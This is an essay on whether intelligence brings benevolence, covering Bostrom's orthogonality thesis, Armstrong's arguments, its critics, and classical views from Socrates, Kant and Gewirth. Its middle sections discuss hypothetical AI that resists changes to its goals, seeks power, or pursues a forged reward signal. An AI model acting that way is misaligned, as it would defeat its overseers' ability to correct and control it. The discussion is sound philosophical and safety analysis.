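# Does intelligence bring benevolence, and is compassion a weakness? The orthogonality thesis and the evolution of cooperation

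## What is meant by intelligence, benevolence and compassion

Philosophers have long asked whether intelligence and goodwill go together, and psychologists, evolutionary biologists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have since taken up the question. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that virtue is a kind of knowledge, so nobody knowingly does wrong. If he was right, anyone who understands enough will also be good.

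One popular belief is that the cleverer a being is, the kinder it will be. Another is that compassion is for the weak, and that the strong and clever outgrow it. Both assume that an agent's abilities determine what it cares about. An agent here is anything that pursues goals, which includes people, animals and perhaps machines.

The first belief is widespread, at least in Britain. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, ran nine studies with 3,895 participants and registered their plans before collecting the data. In one study, people read that experts had found a man called Tom, or an AI called OmegaAI, to be either extremely high or very low in intelligence. Those who read the "extremely high" version rated the agent as more moral. In a later study, the researchers told participants to take intelligence to mean only effectiveness at reaching one's goals, whatever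 those might be. Participants still expected the more intelligent agent to care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. In the final study, participants expected a boost in intelligence to make an agent both more trustworthy and more dangerous. These findings don't show whether the belief is true, which we can judge only once we know what the words in it mean.

### Intelligence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, whatever those ends are. A burglar who studies a household for a month to plan a quick break-in shows intelligence in this sense, and so does a locksmith who works out how to keep burglars out.

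Psychologists who study differences between people usually use "intelligence" to mean what performance on different mental tests has in common. In a large group, people who do well on one test, such as vocabulary, arithmetic or completing patterns, tend to do well on the others. Charles Spearman described this in 1904 and proposed that a single general factor, which psychologists call *g*, underlies what the scores share. IQ tests estimate *g*. An IQ score ranks a person relative to others of the same age, with 100 as the average. Because *g* is derived from comparisons among humans, there is no particular reason to assume that a chess program or an octopus has one. Among people, *g* probably overlaps a good deal with Bostrom's means-ends skill, but the two should not be treated as the same thing.

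Reason also has an older and more demanding sense, which includes caring about the right things. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man with "Future-Tuesday-Indifference". The man dreads future pain as anyone does, unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest ache on Wednesday, even though he suffers and hates it when Tuesday arrives. Parfit thought such a preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but he points out that the man may foresee exactly what will happen to him and plan for it impeccably. The man is then highly intelligent in the means-ends sense but, if Parfit is right, unreasonable in the older sense.

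The choice between these senses decides a good deal in advance. Suppose that caring about others is part of what "intelligent" means. Then "intelligent beings are benevolent" is true by definition, and it is no comfort to anyone who has to deal with a being that plans superbly and cares about nobody, since that being merely fails to earn the adjective. Bostrom's own reason for preferring the thin sense is practical: a system that falls short of full rationality, as philosophers understand it, may still be very powerful, and people will want to predict what it does. The plain word is best kept for the thin sense. "General intelligence" can then stand for something broader, which includes the ability to examine and judge one's own goals, with no guarantee that the judging goes well. (It is an awkward term, because it sounds like Spearman's factor and has little to do with it.)

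### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps to achieve something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives the example of a woman who wants an espresso and believes that the best place to get one is the bar on Main Street, so she wants to go to Main Street. If she also believes that the bus there leaves from a certain stop at ten, she wants to be at that stop by then. Such a chain of desires has to start with a final goal, in her case perhaps the pleasure of the coffee, because otherwise it would go back for ever or run in a circle.

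A rough way to tell the two kinds of goal apart is to change the belief and see which goal remains. If the woman learns that the bar has closed, she stops wanting to go to Main Street but still wants the coffee.

Intelligence in the thin sense helps someone find better means to a goal, such as a quicker bus. Bostrom argues in his orthogonality thesis that, in principle, it hardly limits which final goals they can have.

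### Benevolence and its neighbours

Benevolence is wanting others to fare well for their own sake, so it is by definition a final goal. Philosophers often call the same motive altruism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* explains that it requires neither sacrifice nor the absence of other motives. A man who is too ill to use his theatre ticket and rings the box office so that someone else can have the seat acts purely for another's good and loses nothing. A driver who slows down near playing children may care about them and also wish to stay out of court, and her caution is still partly benevolent. Someone who returns a borrowed book merely because they promised to is acting morally but not benevolently, because the lender's welfare is not part of their reason.

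An agent that lacks benevolence need not be selfish. Bishop Joseph Butler observed in 1726 that a vengeful person wants someone else to be harmed, which is different from wanting one's own good. An agent can also be indifferent to people's welfare. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of a student of literature who wants every generation to have readers fit for James Joyce's *Ulysses*, but doesn't care whether those readers are any better off.

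Some philosophers, called psychological egoists, deny that benevolence exists. They hold that we help others only as a means to our own good. One argument for this treats every desire as a kind of hunger. According to this argument, a hungry person wants food for the satisfaction of having eaten, and someone who gives a present likewise wants the satisfaction of having pleased someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of parents who set money aside so that their children will prosper long after the parents have died. The parents will feel no satisfaction then, and they get little now because they cannot be sure that the plan will work. They want the children's prosperity itself. This seems right, and it defeats the argument from hunger, though experimental psychologists still dispute how often people are moved in this way.

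Compassion is narrower than benevolence because it is always a response to suffering. The psychologists Goetz, Keltner and Simon-Thomas (2010), in *Compassion*, define it as the feeling that arises in witnessing another's suffering and that motivates a desire to help. They treat it as a passing emotion, while some other researchers treat it as a lasting attitude. Goetz and her colleagues quote Darwin's remark that a mother may passionately love her sleeping baby and yet hardly be said to feel sympathy for it. She is still benevolent towards the baby. On their account, pity is closely related to compassion but includes a judgement that the sufferer is one's inferior.

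Empathy is sharing or understanding what another feels. The Global Compassion Coalition's *What is Compassion* (2026) distinguishes cognitive empathy, which is understanding the feeling, from affective empathy, which is sharing it. A person can have either without wanting to help. Researchers use the word "empathy" inconsistently, which makes the research hard to interpret. The psychologist Daniel Batson, for instance, uses it for a family of feelings that includes sympathy and compassion, so his results about empathy are really about something close to what Goetz and colleagues call compassion.

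Cooperation is behaviour that benefits another at some loss to oneself, whatever the motive. The loss may be temporary, with the other party later making up for it. In *Social semantics*, the evolutionary biologists West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) add the condition that natural selection must favour the behaviour at least partly because it benefits the recipient. They do this to exclude cases such as an elephant producing dung, which benefits dung beetles but would be odd to call cooperation.

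Biologists use "altruism" in another sense. An organism is biologically altruistic when its behaviour lowers its own fitness, meaning its expected number of offspring, and raises that of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives the examples of vampire bats that regurgitate blood for group members that have failed to feed, and sterile workers in ant and bee colonies, which spend their lives helping the queen reproduce. The behaviour doesn't have to be intentional, and ants presumably have no intention to help. West and colleagues count effects on fitness over a lifetime, so they would class a bat's gift of blood as mutually beneficial, not altruistic, if it raised the bat's own fitness overall.

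Biological and psychological altruism can each occur without the other. A worker ant is biologically altruistic but has no concern for anyone's welfare. Parents who want their child to flourish for the child's own sake are benevolent, but a biologist would not count their help as altruism, because it typically raises their own fitness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this point from Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson. It follows that an evolutionary account of why parents love their children does not make the love a pretence, and that selfish evolution does not imply selfish people. That inference is common, and the biologist Michael Ghiselin expressed it memorably in 1974: "Scratch an 'altruist' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed".

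### A torturer, a trader and a nurse

A skilled torturer can have a high degree of cognitive empathy. He notices which threat changes the prisoner's breathing, and he can tell a real collapse from a feigned one. He may even have some affective empathy and wince now and then, but he would be compassionate only if he were concerned about the suffering and wished to relieve it. He is malicious if he wants the pain for its own sake, whereas if he only wants information, causing pain is an instrumental goal. More intelligence would make him a more effective torturer in either case. Myers and Everett make a similar distinction between moral competence (knowing the norms, foreseeing harm, being able to justify an act) and moral motivation. They point to research on psychopathy, which suggests that a person can understand moral norms quite well and have little motivation to follow them.

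A market trader may give honest weight because his customers come back every week. This is cooperation, since each honest sale costs him the few coins he could have made by cheating. But if repeat custom is his only reason, the customers' welfare is only a means to it, and he has no reason to be honest with a tourist who will never return, or with anyone on his last day before he sells the stall. He may also be fond of his customers. In an ordinary week he would behave the same way for either reason, so someone who has seen him only in ordinary weeks cannot tell whether he cares about his customers or only wants their custom.

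The nurse works on a burns ward and changes dressings all day. She does not feel her patients' pain, and her hands are probably steadier for it. But she sees that they are in pain, is moved by it, and wants it to stop. Richard Lazarus, one of the theorists whom Goetz and colleagues review, held that compassion is "an emotion of its own" rather than a sharing of the other person's state. On that view, she is fully compassionate with hardly any affective empathy. Her wages don't change this, just as the fear of prosecution made no difference in the case of the careful driver. A colleague who does the same work just as gently, but out of duty and without being moved, may well be benevolent, but she is not compassionate by the definition of Goetz and colleagues, which requires a feeling.

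### What "goes with" can mean

The claim that benevolence goes with intelligence may mean that intelligence entails benevolence, so that no intelligent agent could lack it. One callous genius is enough to refute this, even if that genius is only possible and doesn't actually exist.

The claim may instead be that becoming more intelligent causes an agent to become kinder. Myers and Everett presented this version to participants through a story in which Tom takes a pill that raises his intelligence from very low to superhuman, or a breakthrough in machine learning does the same for OmegaAI, and nothing else about the agent changes. In the study that measured moral motivation separately, participants rated it higher after the change, with a standardised effect of 0.56 for Tom and 1.07 for the AI. These figures measure what people expect. Testing whether they are right would require a real intervention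 that changed an agent's intelligence and left everything else alone.

The claim may instead be that intelligence and benevolence are correlated, so that the more intelligent members of some population are kinder on average. This can be true without either trait causing the other. For example, a good school might raise its pupils' test scores and also teach them to be more considerate. Myers and Everett note that the orthogonality thesis is compatible with such a correlation, because it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how often each occurs.

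Correlations are easy to over-read, and some arithmetic helps. Suppose that intelligence and kindness both follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), jointly as well as singly, and that they correlate at *r* = 0.2, a figure chosen purely for illustration. What share of the people above the median in intelligence are also above the median in kindness? Write the standardised kindness score as *r* times the intelligence score plus an independent remainder. Plotted on a plane with intelligence on one axis and the remainder on the other, the population forms a round cloud, equally dense in every direction. "Above the median in intelligence" is then one half of the plane and "above the median in kindness" is another half, tilted against the first, and the two halves overlap in a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(*r*). Dividing the wedge by the half-plane's angle, π, gives the share:

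1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

For *r* = 0.2, the probability that someone above the median in intelligence is also above the median in kindness is about 0.56. Out of 1,000 people, 500 are above the median in intelligence, and about 282 of those are also above the median in kindness, compared with 250 if there were no correlation. Even among people two standard deviations above the average in intelligence, roughly the top 2%, about a third would be less kind than the median person. So a correlation of this size can be real and show up reliably in large samples, yet have many exceptions.

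A correlation between intelligence and kindness holds only for the population in which someone measured it. If a hospital hires only doctors who are either very clever or very kind, the two traits may correlate negatively among its staff even if they correlate positively in the town outside, because the hospital has turned away everyone who was neither. Applying a human correlation to other kinds of minds is a much larger extrapolation. Bostrom pictures all human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds, where the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. Even a well-established trend within that cluster is weak evidence about minds outside it.

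## What the orthogonality thesis says and how it is argued

Nine years before he named the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom (2003) considered in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* what might motivate a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. He allowed that it might think better than we do about ethics, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking, but its designers would have to specify its original goals. A superintelligence designed to want only to serve humanity would have no desire to rebel. But its designers could instead make it want only to produce as many paperclips as possible, and it would then resist any attempt to change that goal.

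### Bostrom's wording

In 2012 Bostrom stated the idea in general form: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He restated it without the geometry. "More or less any level of intelligence" can, "in principle", go together with "more or less any final goal". Orthogonal lines are at right angles, and Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence along one axis and goals along the other, on which every point is a possible agent. (Nobody could really draw the second axis, since goals have no natural order.)

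"Possible agents" are those that could exist without contradiction, whether or not anyone ever makes one. The phrase "in principle" likewise limits the thesis to what is possible. The thesis implies that a superintelligence devoted to human welfare is as possible as one devoted to paperclips. Bostrom points out in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans, would be easy in practice. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky concludes in *Orthogonality Thesis* that people can build a nice AI, but that if they try and get it wrong, the AI will not become nice on its own.

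The restriction to final goals matters because intelligence affects instrumental ones. For example, a clever agent drops a plan that isn't working. Bostrom also argues that agents with very different final goals will often want the same means, such as resources and their own survival, which he calls instrumental convergence. So if every highly intelligent agent wanted electricity, or wanted to keep its promises to stronger neighbours, that would not be evidence against orthogonality, whereas universal benevolence would be evidence against it because benevolence is a final goal.

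"More or less" covers some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated set of goals. A goal also has to be connected to an agent's decisions to count as the agent's goal, and that may take some processing power. A mind that can alter itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. These exceptions give little reason to expect intelligent beings to be kind. Caring about others' welfare is a fairly complicated goal, so the point about memory may rule out some benevolent systems of very low intelligence, but it does not rule out highly intelligent systems that are callous.

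Bostrom's examples of final goals are counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the decimals of pi forever, and making as many paperclips as possible in the part of the universe that the agent can affect. These goals involve no malice, and hardly any human would hold them for their own sake. Bostrom suggests that an evolved alien would probably have motives related to food, injury or offspring, and might resent free-riders if it were social. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things.

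He adds that an AI with such a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human-like values. The thesis does not depend on this engineering claim, which is plausible if programmers have to write the goal into the code by hand. It is much more doubtful for systems that learn from enormous quantities of human writing, because that writing is full of human values and rarely mentions the sand on Boracay.

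### Why intelligence and not rationality

Parfit imagined a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The example shows why Bostrom states the thesis in terms of intelligence, since the man can plan superbly even if his preference is irrational. He might book a painful dental treatment for a Tuesday and refuse an anaesthetic that would leave his jaw slightly sore on Wednesday. He might also ask a stubborn friend to drive him there, because he knows that on the day he will dread the drill and want to cancel.

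Bostrom applies the same reasoning to morality. He argues that the thesis could still hold even if there were objective moral facts and every fully rational being understood them, was moved to act on them, and was therefore good to some degree. An agent might lack the faculty needed to understand moral facts and still predict and plan very well, and the thesis requires only that such an agent be possible.

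Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction and planning, so his thesis does not refute the older view that full rationality includes goodness. A philosopher can hold that view and accept everything Bostrom claims about intelligence. To contradict Bostrom, the philosopher would have to show that an agent without moral understanding must also be worse at prediction or planning, rather than just redefine "intelligent."

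### If beliefs can motivate by themselves

David Hume held that no belief, even one about what is good, can move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, an agent could learn everything there is to know without acquiring a new final goal. Many philosophers reject Hume's view, but Bostrom suggests three ways the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong.

One defence of the thesis is that an agent may have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivate it to do. A paperclip maker might feel some reluctance to kill because it believes killing is wrong, but want paperclips far more. This defence works if moral beliefs motivate only to some extent. However, it weakens the thesis slightly, because the agent now has a second, weaker motive that it did not choose and cannot get rid of. An opponent who thinks that real moral knowledge outweighs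 every other desire will reject the defence.

Alternatively, an extremely intelligent agent might never form the moral beliefs that would motivate it. To predict people, it would presumably need to know what they think is wrong, but it could know that people think cruelty is wrong without believing so itself, much as an atheist historian can know a church's doctrines in detail. Yudkowsky imagines a paperclip maker that predicts with extreme accuracy everything humans will say and think about value. Anyone who insists that it still lacks moral understanding has to accept that this lack doesn't affect its predictions.

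Bostrom's remaining suggestion is that a system could be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to what we call beliefs and desires, so a theory about how beliefs motivate humans wouldn't apply to it. This is the weakest of the three suggestions, because Bostrom has to add that someone could build such a system to pursue any given goal, which is close to what he is trying to show.

All three are defences against one objection. The positive argument is that an agent can search for the best plan for any goal. Yudkowsky gives the example of aliens who credibly offer us a million dollars for every paperclip. We could work out how to make a great many without special difficulty. We would study metallurgy and remember to eat, and none of our calculations would depend on our doing it for money. So an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same calculations.

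He distinguishes two versions of the conclusion. The weak form is that some possible agent pursues the goal. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything, so it can be as good at making paperclips as an equally able agent that is paid to make them. The weak form could be true and the strong form false if, for instance, a mind could go on wanting paperclips only by being unable to notice how pointless they are, and this blindness also made it worse at other kinds of thinking. Both forms exclude hopeless goals, such as making the number of apples on a table odd and even at once.

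### Armstrong's argument

Stuart Armstrong, then Bostrom's colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, pointed out in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent at all. The same is true of an agent that wants to impress people who want it to be less efficient.

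Armstrong therefore sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to describe. His claim is only about which agents can exist, not about how goals change as an agent becomes more intelligent. Low intelligence needs no separate argument, because anyone can make an agent stupider, so he has to show only that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals.

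Armstrong begins with AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward-seeking agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced what it has observed so far. It gives a program *n* bits long the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations count for more. It then uses those weights to choose the action with the highest expected total reward. The goal enters this procedure only through the reward. If we replace a reward for curing patients with a reward for making paperclips, everything else stays the same. Armstrong concludes that the thesis seems true in this extreme theoretical case.

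Yudkowsky's discussion reveals a gap in the argument from AIXI. AIXI-tl, a version that a computer could in theory run, can only be made to care about its own sensory data, such as the reward signal. It would not be easy to make it care about diamonds out in the world. If we reward such an agent for making paperclips, it pursues the signal, and a forged signal would do just as well. Armstrong considers only measurable goals and leaves aside the difficult question of what a measurement refers to. So AIXI supports the thesis only for goals about rewards, a much narrower range than "more or less any final goal".

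The other difficulty is that AIXI is impossible to build, and even its computable variants would need impractical amounts of computing power. Armstrong answers with a thought experiment in which a super-agent like AIXI, with limitless resources and some goal G, sets out to design an AI that could exist in our world and would achieve G. The super-agent would be intelligent enough to find the best design available. If it succeeded, that design would describe a highly intelligent agent with goal G that could physically exist, even though the super-agent itself could not.

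This argument is ingenious, but if no efficient physical agent could have goal G, the super-agent would fail to design one however clever it was, just as it would fail to find a largest prime number. A super-agent that wanted paperclips might also do best by designing a worker that made them for some other reason, such as a love of praise. The thought experiment makes it easier to see how odd it would be to deny the thesis, but it doesn't show that the denial is false.

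Armstrong seems to see its role in much the same way, because he then lists what someone who denies the thesis must believe. They must believe that there is some goal G that no efficient real-world agent can have, and that a human society that badly wanted to build such an agent would fail even with a million years and huge resources. They must also believe that no pattern of rewards could train an intelligent agent to follow G, and that no environment could cause such an agent to evolve. Finally, they must believe that a rich and highly motivated human society could not achieve G itself, which Armstrong finds especially implausible.

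This claim is hard to believe, but someone who denies the thesis may not be committed to it. If someone threatened to destroy a society unless it made paperclips, the society would make them, but its final goal would be survival. Armstrong can reply that by his definition an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. The society ends up with paperclips wherever it starts, so paperclips are among its goals. Whether his list counts against the denier therefore depends partly on whether we define goals by behaviour or by what an agent wants for its own sake. The behavioural definition is often good enough for predicting what a powerful system will do, but it is less suitable for discussing benevolence, which concerns what an agent cares about and not only what it brings about.

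### From "can exist" to "could be built"

Even if an agent with a particular goal could exist, people might not be able to build it. Armstrong argues that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can give it an enormous range of goals. Some designs have a separate component that ranks outcomes, which the builders could replace. An AI modelled closely on a particular person could have that person's goals, and human goals range from those of saints to those of serial killers.

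He also proposes a way to go beyond the human range. Someone with a gun to their head will do almost anything, and the gun doesn't make them less intelligent. So an engineer could combine a capable agent that wants to survive with a simple monitor that threatens to erase it unless goal G is being achieved. The combined system would then pursue G.

Armstrong admits that the thesis looks most vulnerable for superintelligence, because the process that produces one might be unable to give it certain goals. He considers "convergence", in which every superintelligence that humans design would end up with one of a small set of goals, and the weaker "incompleteness", in which no such superintelligence could have goals from certain large categories.

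Armstrong thinks convergence is very unlikely. If it were true, a builder with goal G who tried to make a successor with the same goal would fail every time, even when forewarned. He also considers an oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions truthfully. A human-level AI with goal G could ask it which action would best achieve G, and the pair would amount to a superintelligence with goal G. He concedes that his case against incompleteness is weaker.

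Most of these arguments assume that someone can already put a chosen goal into a machine or already has a truthful oracle. Today's large AI models have no component into which their makers can insert a goal. The makers adjust a network by training, and it is hard to find out what goals, if any, the trained network has. A goal could therefore be possible in principle even if no method that people actually use could produce it. This does not contradict the thesis, which, as Yudkowsky explains, requires only that at least one suitable design exist among all possible designs. Armstrong writes that his results do not "prove" the thesis for agents we could build, though he thinks they make it more likely.

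The unreachable goals would also not necessarily be the bad ones. Yudkowsky reports that, if he understands the AI researcher Paul Christiano correctly, Christiano gives significant probability to the view that only some goals can remain stable in powerful systems that examine themselves. If that view is right, benevolent goals may be among the unstable ones.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises the more basic objection that the thesis assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Classical decision theory builds in this separation by representing what an agent knows and what it prefers as independent variables. But values are part of evolved intelligence, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish.

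This seems right about animals, and it is a good reason not to picture a brain as a planning engine with a goal plugged into it. But it doesn't show that the values have to be kind. What a spider learns depends on its needs. Even if intelligence always comes with values, those values may differ between minds with different histories. The paper's complaint that stories about AIs with bizarre goals are "highly unrealistic" is about how likely such AIs are, while the thesis is only that they are possible.

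### Possibility and probability

Bostrom describes several ways to predict the goals of real agents. If competent designers build an AI to pursue a certain goal, we can expect it to pursue that goal. If engineers copy a human brain into a computer, the copy may inherit the person's motives. The thesis is also consistent with intelligence and goals being correlated among agents that actually exist, and with bad goals being unlikely. Similarly, a printing press can print any sequence of letters, and nearly all of those sequences are gibberish, but most printed pages make sense.

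Sasha Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, accuses some people who worry about AI of forgetting this. The essay addresses effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good. Cooper calls their reasoning a "motte and bailey", a term taken from the tower (motte) and yard (bailey) of a medieval castle. Someone who argues this way makes a bold claim that is hard to defend (the bailey), then retreats to a safer one when challenged (the motte).

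The more easily defended claim is that almost any motives could in theory accompany high intelligence, so AI will not necessarily be friendly. People can confuse this with stronger claims. One is that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI. Another is that intelligence and motives have almost nothing to do with each other, which would make a friendly AI extremely unlikely. Cooper thinks the language of Bostrom's and Armstrong's papers encourages the confusion. The word "orthogonal" surely adds to it, because in statistics people often use it to mean "uncorrelated".

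The blogger SE Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, accepts the basic thesis as roughly correct but disputes how people reason from the number of possible minds. Gyges quotes an older text's warning that a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function, meaning a random ranking of outcomes, would do nothing that we consider worthwhile. This would apply if someone drew a mind at random, but developers start from existing systems and from data that humans produced.

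Let *p*(*m*) be the probability that some process of building AI produces the mind *m*. The probability of getting a benevolent mind is the sum of *p*(*m*) over all the benevolent ones. If every mind is equally probable, this sum equals the benevolent share of all possible minds, but otherwise the two can differ. Suppose that this share is one in a trillion. A process that made every mind equally probable would almost certainly produce a mind that is not benevolent, but one that favored benevolent minds could still produce one nine times out of ten.

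Yudkowsky does count minds in this way. He writes that if a mind takes a million bits to specify, any claim that some mind has a given property has 2^1,000,000 chances to be true. This gives some support to the claim that such a mind could exist, but it has no bearing on how likely anyone is to build one. Still, the fact that developers don't choose minds at random doesn't show that their methods favour benevolence. Human writing contains a great deal of both cruelty and kindness, and a model could learn about both without being motivated by either. Gyges accepts that incautious developers could still cause a catastrophe, but objects to the belief that they inevitably will.

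Careful writers combine orthogonality with other premises when they argue that AI could be dangerous. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) sets out this argument in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* Instrumental convergence is supposed to show that agents with most possible final goals tend to seek power. Orthogonality adds that high intelligence doesn't guarantee that an agent will have the particular goals, such as a concern for human welfare, that would stop it from seeking power. A further premise is that it is hard to give an AI the right goals, or at least to be confident before releasing it that we have succeeded. The conclusion is that we shouldn't be *extremely* confident, before we release a highly capable agent, that it will not seek power.

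This seems to be the best answer to Cooper. Orthogonality removes one reason for confidence, the belief that a system clever enough to be dangerous would also be good. Evidence that danger is likely has to come from the other premises. Tarsney finds it unclear whether giving AI the right goals will be hard. MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, lists orthogonality as only one of three sources of danger and qualifies it with the words "in principle". Cooper's charge is therefore unfair to these careful statements, but it applies to anyone who infers the likely behaviour of a real mind directly from the variety of possible minds.

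Those other premises are open to dispute. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that an AI with slightly wrong goals need not be dangerous. For example, it might value people's drinking green tea a little too highly. The argument for catastrophe works only if the AI cares far too little about whether humanity loses all its power, or wants something else so much that it would accept that loss.

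Thorstad agrees that training sometimes instils the wrong goal. In one experiment he discusses, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. But he notes that many such examples involve very simple systems, and he finds none that comes close to the kind of error a catastrophe would require.

He also told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This counts against the old idea that a machine would be too literal-minded to understand what people mean by an instruction. It is much weaker evidence about motives, because an agent that knew the right answer but did not care about it could have given the same reply.

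## Whether knowing what is right makes an agent do it

GPT-4o's sensible reply about the tumours would be more reassuring if knowing what is right were enough to make an agent do it. Several great philosophers believed something close to that. If they were right, there is an argument that leads all the way from intelligence to goodness:

1. There are moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks or wants.
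2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would know them.
3. Knowing them moves an agent to act on them.
4. Therefore, a sufficiently intelligent agent acts well.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, raised this combination as a challenge to Bostrom's account of what a superintelligence would want, although he thought his challenges "far from conclusive". Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, later named it the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and explained why the argument needs every premise. An AI whose only goal is to win games of Go could easily work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments or leave the world with less pleasure. It could accept both facts and carry on, because it cares only about Go. To stop it, there would have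 to be a moral truth that didn't depend on its goals, and the AI would have to be able to discover that truth and change its behaviour as a result.

If there are no such truths, more intelligence could make moral beliefs less likely. Häggström points out that a clever agent is good at avoiding false beliefs, such as the belief that the moon is made of green cheese. If "killing everyone is bad" is true only relative to the goals of the person who says it, a very clever Go player has no reason to accept it.

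The knowledge also has to motivate the agent strongly. Philosophers usually define moral internalism as the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has at least some motivation to do it. Bostrom notes that a stronger desire could outweigh that motivation, so Häggström's version requires that the knowledge compel a sufficiently intelligent agent to act.

### Socrates on doing wrong knowingly

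The idea that knowledge moves us to act goes back at least to Plato's *Protagoras*. Socrates believes that knowledge governs us, and that whoever learns what is good and what is bad will never act against that knowledge. He complains that most people think of knowledge as a kind of slave that pleasure, pain or fear can drag about.

Socrates' argument assumes that pleasure is the only good and pain the only evil. When people call some pleasure bad, he says, they mean only that it later leads to illness, poverty or some other source of pain. If a man drinks heavily tonight although he knows he will be ill tomorrow, people say that pleasure overcame him. But if pleasure and pain are all he has to weigh, he has chosen the option with the worse balance of the two, and Socrates thinks that only a mistake can explain this. Tonight's pleasure seemed larger than it was because it was near. The man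 lacked the skill of measuring near pleasures against distant pains, and Plato has Socrates call this lack "ignorance in the highest degree". He concludes that nobody willingly pursues what they think is evil.

But many smokers know the odds quite precisely and smoke anyway. Plato himself allowed in the *Republic* that a desire can fight with reason and win. According to MIT OpenCourseWare course notes on a similar argument in Plato's *Meno*, the claim that no wrong action is voluntary goes further than the claim that nobody voluntarily does what they *believe* to be wrong. A man who persecutes heretics because he sincerely thinks it is his duty is a counterexample to the first claim but not to the second.

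A more serious limit on what the argument can show about benevolence is that Socrates has people measure their own pleasures and pains. Someone who measured them perfectly would be very prudent, but a tyrant who enjoyed cruelty and was sure he would never suffer for it would make no error of measurement. Plato argues elsewhere, especially in the *Gorgias* and the *Republic*, that injustice always damages the unjust person's own soul. If so, the tyrant would be measuring wrongly after all, but that claim is at least as hard to establish as the one it supports. A machine might well be free of the drinker's problem and always follow its own good, but this would benefit others only if its good included theirs.

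### Kant and Gewirth

Without appealing to self-interest, Immanuel Kant argued in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that morality binds all rational beings, human or not, simply because they are rational. His test is whether you could will that everyone act on the principle you are acting on. For example, a man who needs money considers borrowing it with a promise to repay that he knows he won't keep. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises and his own would get him nothing, so his plan depends on other people not doing the same.

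Kant also considers a prosperous man who harms nobody and helps nobody. He admits that a world of such people could exist, but thinks the man couldn't will it, because the man may one day need help himself. Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, objected in *The Methods of Ethics* that a strong man might weigh the chances of life and decide that he had more to gain if everybody looked after themselves. This objection is more convincing the stronger the man is, so Kant's argument is less likely to hold for a superintelligence.

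Kant held that only a perfectly rational will would follow the moral law without fail. In his view, people can know their duty and not do it because they have inclinations that pull the other way, which is also why they experience the law as a command. So for Kant, an agent reliably does what it knows is right only to the extent that it is rational, in a far more demanding sense than Bostrom's "intelligence".

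The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to get a similar result from much less. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he starts from the bare fact that someone is acting for a purpose, and argues that such a person contradicts themselves unless they respect the freedom and well-being of others. The agent reasons in the first person:

1. I am acting for a purpose, so I regard that purpose as good, or at least as worth acting for.
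2. I cannot achieve this purpose, or nearly any other, without some freedom and well-being. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as goods that I cannot do without.
3. I must therefore hold that other people ought not to take them from me, which amounts to claiming a right to them. If I denied this, I would be accepting that others may remove what I have just said I must have.
4. My ground for claiming this right is that I am an agent with purposes. I would have to make the same claim if I were less clever or had a different name.
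5. Every other agent with purposes has the same ground. So I must accept that they have the right too, or contradict myself.

Gewirth's conclusion, which he calls the Principle of Generic Consistency, is that each agent must act in accordance with the rights of those affected as well as its own. If the argument works, it should also apply to machines. Myers and Everett cite a 2008 proposal by Mark Waser that AI systems under only mild constraints would converge on certain moral systems for this reason. The result would be respect for others' rights, which falls short of benevolence because an agent could respect those rights purely to avoid contradicting itself.

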